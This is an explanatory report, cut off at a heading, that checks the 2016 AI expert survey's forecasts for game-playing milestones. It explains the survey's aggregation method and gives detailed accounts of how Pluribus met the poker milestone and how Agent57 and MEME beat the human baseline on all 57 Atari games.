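# How the 2016 AI expert survey's forecasts for game-playing AI turned out

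## What the survey asked about games and what dates it gave

In the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, machine learning researchers estimated when AI systems would be able to do things ranging from folding laundry to replacing every human worker. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran it with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. Besides broad questions about human-level AI, the survey included 32 narrow tasks, or milestones, seven of which involved playing games: winning at poker, beating professionals at every Atari game, beating the best StarCraft II players, beating the best Go players after limited practice, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, learning an unfamiliar computer game in ten minutes, and playing Angry Birds better than any human.

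Some respondents estimated how likely each milestone was to be reached within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, so the forecasts can now be compared with what AI developers built.

### Who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) presented the survey's main results. The team wrote to everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues for machine learning research. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Most respondents worked in universities. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, because researchers with strong views about AI's future might otherwise have been the most likely to reply. Respondents had somewhat fewer citations and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1 on average) than a random sample of non-respondents, but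 the team considered these differences small.

Each respondent saw four of the 32 milestones, chosen at random, which would have produced 44 answers per milestone if everyone had answered every question. The game milestones received between 24 answers (StarCraft II) and 44 (the unfamiliar game). Because the milestones were assigned at random, a person who dated the StarCraft milestone might never have worked on games. The forecasts therefore reflect the views of machine learning researchers in general, and specialists in game-playing AI might have given different dates.

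Respondents also had little time to study the state of poker programs before answering. The welcome page in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gave a median time of 12 minutes for the whole questionnaire, and the narrow tasks were the fifth of its seven parts. The organisers asked for "current best guesses" and promised $250 to every tenth person who finished.

### What counted as "feasible"

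Respondents forecast when each task would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once at least one of the richest labs "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

So the forecasts concern ability. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible and implies that it became feasible somewhat earlier, since the lab needed time to build the system. But if no lab has ever entered a program in a certain competition, it may be that no lab could win or that no well-funded lab cared to try. Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's narrow tasks in early 2023, counted only publicly disclosed results and warned that this probably undercounts what labs could do. This choice changes the verdict on some of the game milestones scored later in this report.

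Cost also matters little under the definition, because respondents were to imagine one of the richest laboratories in the field working on the task for up to a year. A system could be far too expensive for a university group and still count.

### Two ways of asking, three forecasts

Each respondent received one of two forms of the question. In the fixed-probability form, respondents wrote down how many years it would take for the probability of the task being feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they stated how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The 2017 paper describes the middle horizon as 25 years, but the questionnaire itself has 20.)

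Logically, the two forms should produce the same forecast. A person who thinks there is an even chance of a task being feasible in ten years should write "10" in the first form and "50%" in the second. In practice, people usually gave later dates when they had to attach probabilities to fixed years. Grace and colleagues found such an effect in all of their forecasting questions. Earlier researchers had found it too, but their work did not clearly show which form produces more accurate forecasts, so the team averaged over both.

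The Go milestone shows how widely the results can differ. It required a program to beat the best players after training on no more games than those players had played. According to the medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents given the fixed-probability form expected a 50% chance after 8.5 years, around the start of 2025. Those given the fixed-years form put the chance at 10% within ten years, 25% within twenty and 60% within fifty, which means it reaches 50% sometime between 2036 and 2066. The published paper gives a third figure, 17.6 years, or early 2034.

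That third figure is the aggregate median, which Grace and colleagues obtained in two steps. First they fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers, whichever form the respondent had received. Its curve rises from zero probability on the day of the survey towards 100%, and two parameters set how soon and how steeply it rises. They chose each respondent's parameters to minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

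Then they averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability on respondent i's curve that the task is feasible within t years, and n people answered, the combined forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the aggregate median is the value of t at which F(t) reaches 50%. In other words, it is the date at which the average respondent's probability is one half. It can differ a good deal from the date that the middle respondent would name.

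The distinction matters most when opinion is split. If half of the respondents are almost sure that a task will be feasible within five years, and the other half are almost sure that it will take more than forty, the averaged curve stays close to 50% for 35 years. One or two more answers can then move the year when it crosses 50% by decades.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined this procedure using answers from the 2023 survey, which the organisers had analysed in the same way. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it generally cannot pass through three points, and he found that more than 15% of the individual fits were extremely poor. Using more flexible curves hardly changed the combined forecast. Using the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean changed it more, but he had very little confidence that the median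 was the better choice. The aggregate median is therefore a reasonable summary of the forecasts for the game milestones, but other reasonable summaries would have given different dates.

### The seven forecasts

The table gives the forecasts for each game milestone, with years counted from mid-2016. The years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance come from the fixed-probability form, and the chance within ten years comes from the fixed-years form.

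| Milestone | Answers | Years to 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Date of 50% chance | Chance within ten years (by mid-2026) | Aggregate median, years | Aggregate median, date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 39 | 2 / 4 / 6 | mid-2020 | 90% | 3.0 | mid-2019 |
| Poker | 37 | 1 / 3 / 5.5 | mid-2019 | 70% | 3.6 | early 2020 |
| StarCraft II | 24 | 2 / 5 / 10 | mid-2021 | 70% | 6.0 | mid-2022 |
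| Atari after 20 minutes | 33 | 2 / 5 / 10 | mid-2021 | 40% | 6.6 | early 2023 |
| All Atari games | 38 | 5 / 10 / 15 | mid-2026 | 50% | 8.8 | spring 2025 |
| Unfamiliar game after ten minutes | 44 | 5 / 10 / 15 | mid-2026 | 25% | 12.4 | late 2028 |
| Go with limited practice | 42 | 3.5 / 8.5 / 19.5 | start of 2025 | 10% | 17.6 | early 2034 |

The number of answers combines both forms. If respondents were split about equally between the two, each StarCraft median is based on roughly a dozen people, and even the milestone with the most answers has only about 22 per form. With so few answers, small differences between rows are not very informative.

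For some milestones, including the two involving Atari games, the form of the question affected the answers more than the game did. Respondents given the fixed-probability form expected a 90% chance within ten years that a system could learn half the Atari games in 20 minutes each, while those given the fixed-years form put the chance over the same period at 40%. Failure to reach this milestone by mid-2026 would therefore be a serious forecasting error by the first set of answers, but the more likely outcome by the second.

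AI Impacts wrote that people "consistently give later forecasts" in the fixed-years form. Levermore disagreed with "consistently". He compared ten of the 32 tasks at the ten-year mark and found later forecasts for five, identical forecasts for three and earlier ones for two. One of the identical forecasts was for beating professionals at all Atari games, which had a 50% chance after ten years in both forms. But fixed-probability respondents gave that milestone a 90% chance after 15 years, while fixed-years respondents gave it only 60% after 20. For each of the seven game milestones, the fixed-years form produced a later forecast at some point along the curve.

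The aggregate median is usually later than the 50% date from the fixed-probability form, as expected, because the aggregate includes the more cautious answers. The exceptions are Angry Birds and all Atari games, whose aggregate medians are about a year earlier. An average of probabilities depends on how confident people are, so a few respondents who think a task is nearly solved can raise the combined curve in its early years. With so few answers per form, the exceptions could also be due to chance.

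The predicted order of the milestones depends less on how the question was asked than the predicted dates do. Respondents expected Angry Birds and poker first and StarCraft II soon after, with Go last by five years on the aggregate median. The order in which the milestones were reached is therefore a separate test of the forecasts. Later surveys, including the one behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), again asked researchers to date some of these tasks.

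### Where game AI stood in mid-2016

On 15 March 2016, seven weeks before the survey opened, DeepMind's program AlphaGo finished a five-game Go match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won 4–1. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that computer Go had been stuck at strong amateur level for years, and that experts had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. Respondents had just seen researchers in their own field beat an expert forecast by a decade, which may have made them readier to give early dates for other games, but the survey data can't be used to check this.

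AlphaGo used methods that recur throughout the history of these milestones. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a reward such as points or a win, and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. Nobody has to show it the right move. But the reward often arrives long after the action that led to it, so the system may need an enormous number of attempts to learn which actions mattered.

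Self-play is one way to supply those attempts. The system plays against copies of itself and learns from the results, so it always has another game to play and an opponent at its own level. Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, report that DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between human experts, and then had it play 30 million games against itself. DeepMind repeated the process several times before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, for a total of 100 million games or more. Lake and colleagues estimate that Lee had played about 50,000 games in his life, or one for every 2,000 of AlphaGo's.

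DeepMind refined a "policy network", a neural network that proposes moves, through self-play. The developers then used positions from those games to train a second network, the "value network", which estimates who is winning (*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

Such a program uses tree search to look ahead during a game. It considers possible moves from the current position, then possible replies, then replies to those, so the lines of play branch like a tree. Chess programs traditionally tried to examine every branch to a certain depth. Go has far too many moves for that, and from 2006 onwards Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which examines only a sample of the branches. The program follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a position it has not examined before. In the basic version, it then plays out the rest of the game quickly, using a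 simple rule to choose moves, and records whether it won. It adds that result to a running tally of wins at every position along the line, then starts again from the current position. It visits lines with good tallies more often, and after many repetitions the tallies indicate which move is best. AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks, which it used to choose which moves to explore and to estimate how good a position was.

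The other reference point in mid-2016 was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind had published in 2015. This neural network took in the pixels of an Atari game and estimated how many points would eventually follow from each possible joystick action. DeepMind used the same design for 49 games but trained a new network on each. The questionnaire informed respondents that DQN outperformed professional game testers on 47% of the games, or 23 of the 49. Lake and colleagues credit it with human-level performance or better, a looser standard, on 29 games.

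DQN's weakness was sample efficiency, meaning how little play a system needs to reach a given level. It trained on about 924 hours of each game, while the professional it had to beat had practised for about two. It did especially poorly on Frostbite, in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out, scoring less than 10% of the professional's total. By the time of the survey, improved versions had reached 83% and 96% of that total, but one of them was still at 46% after 231 hours of play and was barely better than random button-pressing after two. In an informal trial, two of the paper's authors watched a couple of minutes of expert play and then beat the professional's average score within 20 minutes of starting to play.

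### What the milestones limited

The organisers worded the tasks to ask for more than AI could already do. AlphaGo had already beaten one of the best Go players, so a plain "beat the best players" would have left little to forecast. The milestone was made harder by allowing "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". Similarly, DQN could outplay professionals on nearly half of its Atari games after hundreds of hours, and one milestone asked for a system that could outplay novices on half of them after 20 minutes.

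AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* lists the full wordings, which include several kinds of restriction. Three milestones limit practice, the Go task by number of games and the 20-minute Atari and unfamiliar-game tasks by playing time. The unfamiliar-game limit applies only to the new game, so the system may train on other games beforehand. In StarCraft II, the system must play from a video of the screen, as a human does, rather than from data that the game software supplies directly. Both Atari tasks rule out game-specific knowledge. The poker task has none of these restrictions, and the Angry Birds task requires only that the levels be new.

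None of the seven milestones limits computing power. A lab may use as many processors as it can afford, in training and during play, and the definition of feasible already assumes one of the best-resourced labs. A system may therefore practise poker, StarCraft II, Angry Birds or the full set of Atari games for the equivalent of many human lifetimes. Where practice is capped, computing power can still help, because a system can go over the same experience repeatedly. In 2015, DQN replayed each frame of its recorded games about eight times on average during training. A lab attempting the 20-minute milestone could replay its 20 minutes thousands of times and stay within the wording.

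## Poker: playing well enough to win the World Series

The survey defined the poker milestone only as "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." The World Series is a yearly run of tournaments in several kinds of poker, and the best known, the Main Event, is played as no-limit Texas hold'em. Respondents given the fixed-probability form expected an even chance of success by mid-2019. In July 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that their program Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. The forecast therefore looks almost exactly right, but Pluribus did not play in a tournament, and whether it met the milestone depends on how much that matters.

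In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the largest bet so far) or raise. The best five-card hand wins the pot, unless all but one player have folded. "No-limit" means that players can bet everything in front of them on any turn. Two players must bet before the first round, and the larger of these forced bets, the big blind, is the unit for measuring winnings.

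### Why hidden cards make poker hard

In chess or Go, both players see the whole position, so a program can choose a move by examining the position alone. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the opponents think it means. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents learn to fold, and the best hand earns almost nothing. So the player must sometimes bet with weak hands. The right way to play one hand depends on how the player would have acted with every other hand they could have been dealt.

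The kind of search that works in Go fails in poker because players have hidden information. Brown and Sandholm use a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors to illustrate the problem. The first player chooses in secret, and then the second player chooses. Suppose a program plays first, looks one move ahead, and assumes that its opponent will pick each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors all appear to be worth zero, so the program might as well play rock every time. An opponent who notices can play paper every time and win.

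Poker programs usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can do better by being the only one to switch. In the equilibrium for Rock-Paper-Scissors, both players choose each option at random a third of the time. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favour neither side.

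*SpinGPT* (2025), which describes a language model built for poker, reports that in 2015, before the survey, the program Cepheus computed a near-perfect equilibrium strategy for two-player "limit" hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. No-limit hold'em was a much larger game, and having more than two players created a different problem. If each player works out an equilibrium separately, they may arrive at different ones, and the resulting mix of strategies may not be an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a six-player program that consistently beat professionals in practice, rather than one that played an equilibrium.

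### Counterfactual regret minimization

Every competitive hold'em program of the period computed its strategy with some form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a type of self-play. The program starts by acting at random in every seat. After each simulated hand, it reviews one player's decisions. Because it controls all the players, it can also play out what would have happened after each action that player did not choose.

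For each action, the program subtracts the average payoff of its current strategy at that decision from the payoff of the action, and adds the result to a running total called the action's regret:

R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v̄

Here v(a) is the payoff of action a, and v̄ is the average payoff, weighted by each action's probability under the current strategy. The next time the program reaches the same decision, it chooses actions with probability proportional to their regrets, ignoring negative ones. If no action has a positive regret, it chooses an action at random.

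Suppose the pot holds $100 on the last betting round, the opponent bets another $100, and the program has a middling hand. For simplicity, the program can only fold or call. From this point on, folding earns nothing, while calling wins $200 if the opponent is bluffing and loses $100 if the opponent has the better hand.

| Simulated hand | Opponent holds | Chance of fold / call | Payoff of fold / call | Average payoff | Total regret, fold / call | New chance of fold / call |
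|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a bluff | 50% / 50% | 0 / +200 | +100 | −100 / +100 | 0% / 100% |
| 2 | a better hand | 0% / 100% | 0 / −100 | −100 | 0 / +100 | 0% / 100% |
| 3 | a better hand | 0% / 100% | 0 / −100 | −100 | +100 / +100 | 50% / 50% |
| 4 | a better hand | 50% / 50% | 0 / −100 | −50 | +150 / +50 | 75% / 25% |

In the first hand, the program's strategy earns $100 on average. Calling would have earned $100 more and folding $100 less, so the program switches entirely to calling. After three losing calls, it moves back towards folding. This is sensible against an opponent who has bluffed once in four hands, because calling breaks even only if one bet in three is a bluff.

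The opponent's strategy changes in the same way. If the program folds too often, bluffing becomes profitable and the simulated opponent bluffs more. If the opponent's bluffs would lose to any call, these adjustments balance when the program calls half the time. A bluff then wins the $100 pot half the time and loses a $100 bet the other half, so it gains nothing on average. In two-player games of this kind, the average of the strategies used during training provably converges to a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players.

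The early hands cause a problem because the program played them at random and their results stay in the totals. In the original method, the first round of training still has a weight of one in a thousand after 1,000 rounds. Brown and Sandholm used a variant that gives later rounds more weight, which reduces the first round's weight to about one in 500,000. They used it only early in training, when it helped most.

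### From two players to six

In 2017, two programs, DeepStack and Libratus, beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. Plaat counts the opponents of both programs among the strongest human players. Libratus, also by Brown and Sandholm, played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days and finished about $1.8 million ahead in chips, an average of roughly $15 a hand, or 15% of the $100 big blind.

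DeepStack searched only partway through a hand, then estimated the value of the resulting position from what each player could infer about the other's cards. Its developers had to solve a huge number of situations in advance to make those estimates possible. Libratus generally started searching in the third betting round and calculated to the end of the hand. Neither approach suited a full table, because each additional player multiplies the number of ways a hand can continue.

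Libratus won its one-on-one match less than a year after the survey closed, but that did not show that a program could win the World Series, because players in the Main Event face a single opponent only at the end.

Pluribus begins with a "blueprint", a rough strategy for the whole game that Brown and Sandholm computed with CFR and without records of human play. A complete strategy would have been far too large. The last betting round alone has about 2.4 billion strategically different combinations of private and shared cards (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). The blueprint sorts these combinations into 200 groups and treats all the hands in a group alike. It also allows at most 14 raise sizes at any decision, although the rules permit any whole-dollar amount between the minimum raise and the player's remaining chips.

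Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours. Brown and Sandholm estimated that this would have cost about $144 at cloud-computing prices of the time. During matches, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors, whereas AlphaGo had used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against Lee Sedol.

Pluribus generally follows the blueprint only in the first betting round. After that, it searches for a better strategy during play:

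1. It estimates how likely each player is to hold each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, given the betting so far.
2. It looks ahead from the start of the current betting round. If more than two players have reached the second round, it stops at the third round or after the second raise, whichever comes first. In later rounds, it looks ahead to the end of the hand.
3. Wherever it stops early, it allows each remaining player to choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often.
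4. It runs CFR on this smaller game to work out what it would do with every hand it could hold, and then plays the action for the hand it does hold.

The third step deals with the Rock-Paper-Scissors problem. Always choosing rock no longer looks harmless if the opponent can switch to paper. Brown and Sandholm call this limited search the most important improvement behind six-player play, and estimate that it reduced the computation and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

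### The matches against professionals

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. Brown and Sandholm divided $50,000 among the professionals according to their results, to encourage them to play their best. The professionals knew which player was the program and could take as long as they liked over each decision.

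Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Card Player, a poker magazine, converts this into 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, the measure players commonly use. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate for six-player poker. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that the rate was lower than those of the two-player programs, but players at a six-player table fold most hands immediately, so they have fewer chances to win money.

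Poker involves so much luck that the standard error is this large even after using a technique called AIVAT, which adjusts each result for the luck of the cards and for chance in the program's own choices. If Pluribus wins a big pot because a lucky card appears, AIVAT subtracts an estimate of what that card was worth. It can also average over the other hands Pluribus could have held, because the program's strategy for each of them is known. The adjustment doesn't favour either side, and it reduces the variance by a factor of about nine, and so the standard error by a factor of three. Without it, the standard error would have been about 75, and a win rate of 48 would have been weak evidence of skill.

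Even with the adjustment, the result is not overwhelming. Brown and Sandholm obtained a p-value of 0.028 using a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was better than its opponents. A two-tailed test, which also allows for it being worse, would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

In a second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not team up against the human, because none of them had information about who its opponents were. Across their 10,000 hands, the two men lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. This result would be statistically significant in a two-tailed test as well as a one-tailed one.

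Fortune (2019) lists Ferguson and another opponent, Greg Merson, as Main Event champions whom Pluribus beat. The data support that claim only for the professionals as a group. Ferguson's loss was 25, with a standard error of 20, so it could have been bad luck. In the main experiment, the standard errors for individual players ranged from 86 to 515. Individual results are so uncertain that little can be concluded from the remark in *SpinGPT* that one top professional finished roughly even.

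Nobody outside the team could repeat the matches with the same program, because Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode but withheld the code. They feared that people would use it to cheat in games played for money.

### Does a cash game count?

Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, doubted that Pluribus settled the question, because the World Series also includes games such as Omaha and Seven Card Stud. She did not know whether those would be hard for a program that could already play Texas hold'em.

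One reader who replied to her thought the natural reading was the Main Event, which would make the other games irrelevant. Another, who had played all three games, expected Seven Card Stud to be relatively easy because its bet sizes are fixed, as in the limit hold'em that Cepheus had mastered. Omaha gives each player more private cards but has the same sequence of play as hold'em, and the size of the pot limits the bets. The same reader believed no leading poker program could learn a new variant without a lot of human tuning. That would be a serious objection if the milestone required one general program, but its wording doesn't, and the survey's definition gives a lab up to a year for the tuning.

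The difference between a cash game and a tournament is a better reason for doubt. Pluribus and its opponents started every hand with 100 big blinds, regardless of how the last hand had ended, so that Brown and Sandholm could treat each hand as a separate sample. In a tournament, players keep what they win and leave when they run out of chips. The blinds also rise, so a stack that was comfortable in the morning may be short by evening, and a strategy computed for 100 big blinds is wrong for a stack of 12.

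Tournament chips also differ from money. Suppose three players are left with 1,000 chips each, and the prizes are $50, $30 and $20. By symmetry, each player can expect $33.33. One player can now bet everything against another, and will finish third with $20 if they lose or hold two-thirds of the chips if they win. Players often estimate what those chips are worth with the Independent Chip Model, which assumes that a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of the chips. On that assumption, the winner can expect $43.33. The player therefore risks $13.33 to gain $10, and needs to win about 57% of the time. A program trained on cash games would accept the bet at anything over 50%.

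However, the milestone is about winning the tournament, and in this model doubling one's chips doubles the chance of finishing first. A program designed only to win the title should accept the bet with a just over 50% chance of winning it, as it would in a cash game. The changing stacks are still a problem, but a rich lab could probably solve it within a year. At $144 each, 200 blueprints for different stack sizes would have cost less than $30,000, and Pluribus already recalculates its strategy during play.

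Main Event tables also usually seat nine or ten players, more than Pluribus faced. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper about an AI player for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, questions whether the six-player result tests multiplayer skill at all. Most players fold in the first betting round, so a large share of hold'em hands soon become two-player contests. If so, Pluribus's record is weak evidence of how well it plays when many players stay in. Going from six players to a full table would also be a smaller change than the number of seats suggests, at least among professionals, who fold more than amateurs.

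Amateurs make up much of the Main Event field, and another reader of Grace's post thought that they would reduce a program's advantage. Pluribus doesn't adjust its strategy to its opponents, whereas a professional facing someone who plays 95% of their hands would change tactics to win as much as possible. Pluribus also estimates opponents' hidden cards by assuming that they bet as it would, so its estimates would be badly off against a reckless player. Such a player would probably still lose money to Pluribus, but perhaps less than to a good professional. Brown and Sandholm tested the program only against professionals, so their results can't show how large the difference would be.

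The same discussion covered the difficulty of playing in person. A program can't sit at a table and handle chips, but the milestone only requires playing "well enough", and a human could carry out the program's decisions.

### What "well enough to win" can mean

Nobody plays well enough to be likely to win the Main Event in a given year. It had 9,208 entrants in 2026, according to Fearless River's *Michael Gagliano Finishes 4th at the 2026 WSOP Main Event* (2026). In 2024 it had 10,112, which WPT's *Meet The Final Table of the 2024 World Series of Poker* (2024) called a record. A player twenty times as likely to win as the average entrant would win a field of 9,208 about once in 460 years.

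The Pluribus results illustrate how luck outweighs skill over a short period. At its win rate against the professionals, the program would gain 48 big blinds on average over 1,000 hands. Without AIVAT's correction, the typical swing from luck would be about 240 big blinds, five times as much.

A single title would therefore be poor evidence of skill, and failing to win one is no evidence against it. The milestone is also too easy if read literally, because a mediocre player can win with enough luck. The only useful interpretation is that the program should play at least as well as the people who win. Pluribus faced suitable opponents for that test, since its pool of 13 included Ferguson and Merson, who had won the Main Event, and Michael Gagliano, who finished fourth in 2026.

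### Poker and general language models

Pluribus was built for one game, and general-purpose language models had not matched it by late 2025. *SpinGPT* reported that year that even the leading models could not play poker competently when simply asked to, and attributed this to a shortage of high-quality poker hand records in their training data, compared with games such as chess. The milestone allows a specialized program, so the weakness of general-purpose models does not affect whether it was met.

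### Verdict

Of the seven game milestones, Levermore counted only poker as met. It was also the only one of the survey's 32 milestones that the median respondent had given a 90% chance of being met by the date he used. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander dated the achievement to 2019, and all three judges he consulted agreed that the poker program Pluribus met the milestone. But when the survey was repeated in 2022, respondents did not expect the task to become feasible until 2027.

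Pluribus appeared on 11 July 2019, three years after the survey. That matches the 50% date from the fixed-probability form and is about half a year before the aggregate median. The task may have become feasible somewhat sooner. Brown and Sandholm published a two-player version of their limited search in 2018, and the blueprint took only eight days to compute, so a leading lab could probably have built such a program within a year of starting in mid-2018. That would make the forecast about a year too late.

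On the lenient reading, the milestone was met on time or slightly early. Pluribus's published matches were all six-player cash games with equal stacks, so someone who takes "the World Series of Poker" to require tournament play at full tables can reasonably say that Pluribus did not demonstrate it.

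## All Atari games: beating professional testers without game-specific knowledge

The Atari milestone was a system that could "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by mid-2026, and those given the fixed-probability form gave it a 10% chance by mid-2021. In March 2020, DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games that researchers commonly use as a test. Whether that met the milestone depends mostly on whether "all Atari games" means those 57 or every Atari game.

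The games are for the Atari 2600, a home console first sold in 1977. Programs play them through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that emulates the console, gives them the screen image and accepts their joystick moves.

### Measuring play against a human

A good score is about 20 points in some Atari games and many thousands in others. To compare them, researchers convert each result into a human-normalised score:

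human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random button-pressing scores 0%, and matching the human baseline scores 100%. To set the baseline, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, then played it about 20 times for up to five minutes each time.

In Skiing, the player steers downhill through a series of gates, and scores are negative because time counts against the player. Random play scores −17,098 and the human baseline is −4,337. An agent that scores −10,000 has covered 7,098 of the 12,761 points between them, so its normalised score is 56%. The best possible result is −3,272, a normalised score of 108%. The tester was close to perfect, so a program can win only by a small margin.

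Most games allow much higher scores, and a few enormous ones can hide complete failures in an average. The table shows the results that Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) reported in *Agent57* for their program and its main rivals, all from DeepMind. R2D2 is a descendant of DQN with a memory of earlier moments in the game, and Never Give Up adds a reward for exploring. MuZero plans ahead using a learned model of the game. The capped average counts any score above 100% as 100%.

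| Program | Games above the human baseline | Median score | Capped average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 51 | 2,382% | 89.9% |
| Never Give Up | 51 | 1,360% | 95.1% |
| R2D2 | 52 | 1,936% | 94.3% |
| Agent57 | 57 | 1,933% | 100% |

MuZero has the highest median of the four. It scored 27,469% in Beam Rider, with 100% matching the tester, but did no better than random play in Venture. The milestone covers all games, so a high score in one doesn't make up for failing in another.

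### Why the last games were hard

The survey gave Frostbite as an example of a difficult game because it requires planning towards sub-goals. By 2020 Frostbite was no longer a main obstacle, and Badia and colleagues left it out of their list of ten challenging games.

Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye were on that list because a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points, and until then a system that learns from reward has nothing to learn from. Pitfall also takes points away. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) note that random exploration in Pitfall loses far more points than it gains, so programs learn to do nothing.

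Skiing and Solaris are hard because rewards come long after the actions that caused them. Missing a gate in Skiing adds a five-second penalty, but the program receives its score only at the end of the run. It then has to identify which of its many moves was the mistake.

### How Agent57 works

Like DQN, Agent57 estimates how much future reward will follow from each joystick action. Many copies of the program play at once and add their experience to a shared store. A central learner trains on sequences from the store, favouring those where its estimates were most wrong, and regularly sends the updated network to the copies.

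To make the program explore, DeepMind added a bonus for novelty to the game's own points. The program compares each new screen with those it has already seen in the current game, and the less familiar the screen, the larger the bonus. It then multiplies the bonus by a number between 1 and 5, which is higher for screens that are less familiar across all the games it has played. A room it has visited in thousands of earlier games still earns a bonus the first time it appears in a new one, which encourages the program to pass through familiar rooms and reach those beyond.

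Too much interest in novelty makes a program wander about instead of scoring. Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies, or ways of choosing actions, at the same time. Policy j tries to maximize

game points + βⱼ × novelty bonus

where βⱼ is zero for a policy that cares only about points and larger for more exploratory ones.

The policies also differ in how much weight they give to distant rewards. Each has a discount factor γ, and a reward t actions away counts for γᵗ of its value. Agent57's discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999. Atari programs typically choose about 15 actions per second, so a reward one minute away is 900 actions away. It counts for about 0.01% of its value at the lower setting and 91% at the higher one. The result of a ski run would barely affect the choices of a program with the lower setting. The exploratory policies generally have lower discount factors than the policies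 that pursue points.

Never Give Up had combined novelty bonuses with a family of policies, but it used one network to estimate both points and novelty. Badia and colleagues used a simple test to show why this causes trouble. A program moves around a room that is empty except for one coin, and taking the coin earns a point and ends the episode. A policy rewarded for points should go straight to the coin, while one rewarded for novelty should avoid it and visit the rest of the room. As the researchers increased the novelty bonus, the single network became worse at learning the direct route. Agent57 estimates points and novelty with separate networks, which largely solved the problem. In the game Surround, this change alone took Never Give Up from random to nearly optimal play.

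The program also has to decide which of its 32 policies to use. It treats the decision as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines: a gambler facing several machines must divide their plays between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Before each game, Agent57 rates every policy by

average recent score + c / √(number of recent tries)

where c is a constant. The second term gives policies that it has rarely tried another chance. During training, each copy of the program uses the top-rated policy half of the time and a random one otherwise. It considers only its last 160 games, because a policy that was useless early in training may become the best one later.

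The bandit lets the same program behave differently in each game. In Skiing, it settled on a long horizon as soon as the program began to learn. In Hero, it generally selected exploration and a short horizon throughout. R2D2 could also beat the tester at Skiing with its discount factor fixed at 0.9999, but that setting made it unstable in other games.

Finally, DeepMind doubled the length of the sequences over which the network learns to use its memory, from 80 steps to 160. This slowed learning at first but raised final scores, especially in Solaris.

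### From 78 billion frames to 390 million

Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames per game. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye took longer, and Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames. The console shows 60 frames per second, so 78 billion frames amount to 41 years of continuous play.

Two and a half years later, DeepMind reached the same level with far less experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes a program called MEME that beat the baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames per game, or 75 days of play. The reduction in experience ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing, with a median of 35-fold.

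MEME is a modified version of Agent57. Agent57 trained each policy only on the experience that policy had collected, whereas MEME trains all 32 policies on experience collected by any of them and reuses stored experience more often. Both changes tend to make learning unstable, so MEME compares its current estimates with those of a slightly older copy of the network and ignores updates that would widen an already large gap between them.

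Agent57's 41 years of play on Skiing and MEME's 75 days are equally acceptable under the milestone. But MEME's result makes Agent57's more convincing, because it shows that success on all 57 games didn't depend on one exact design or an extreme amount of play.

### Were the human opponents professional testers?

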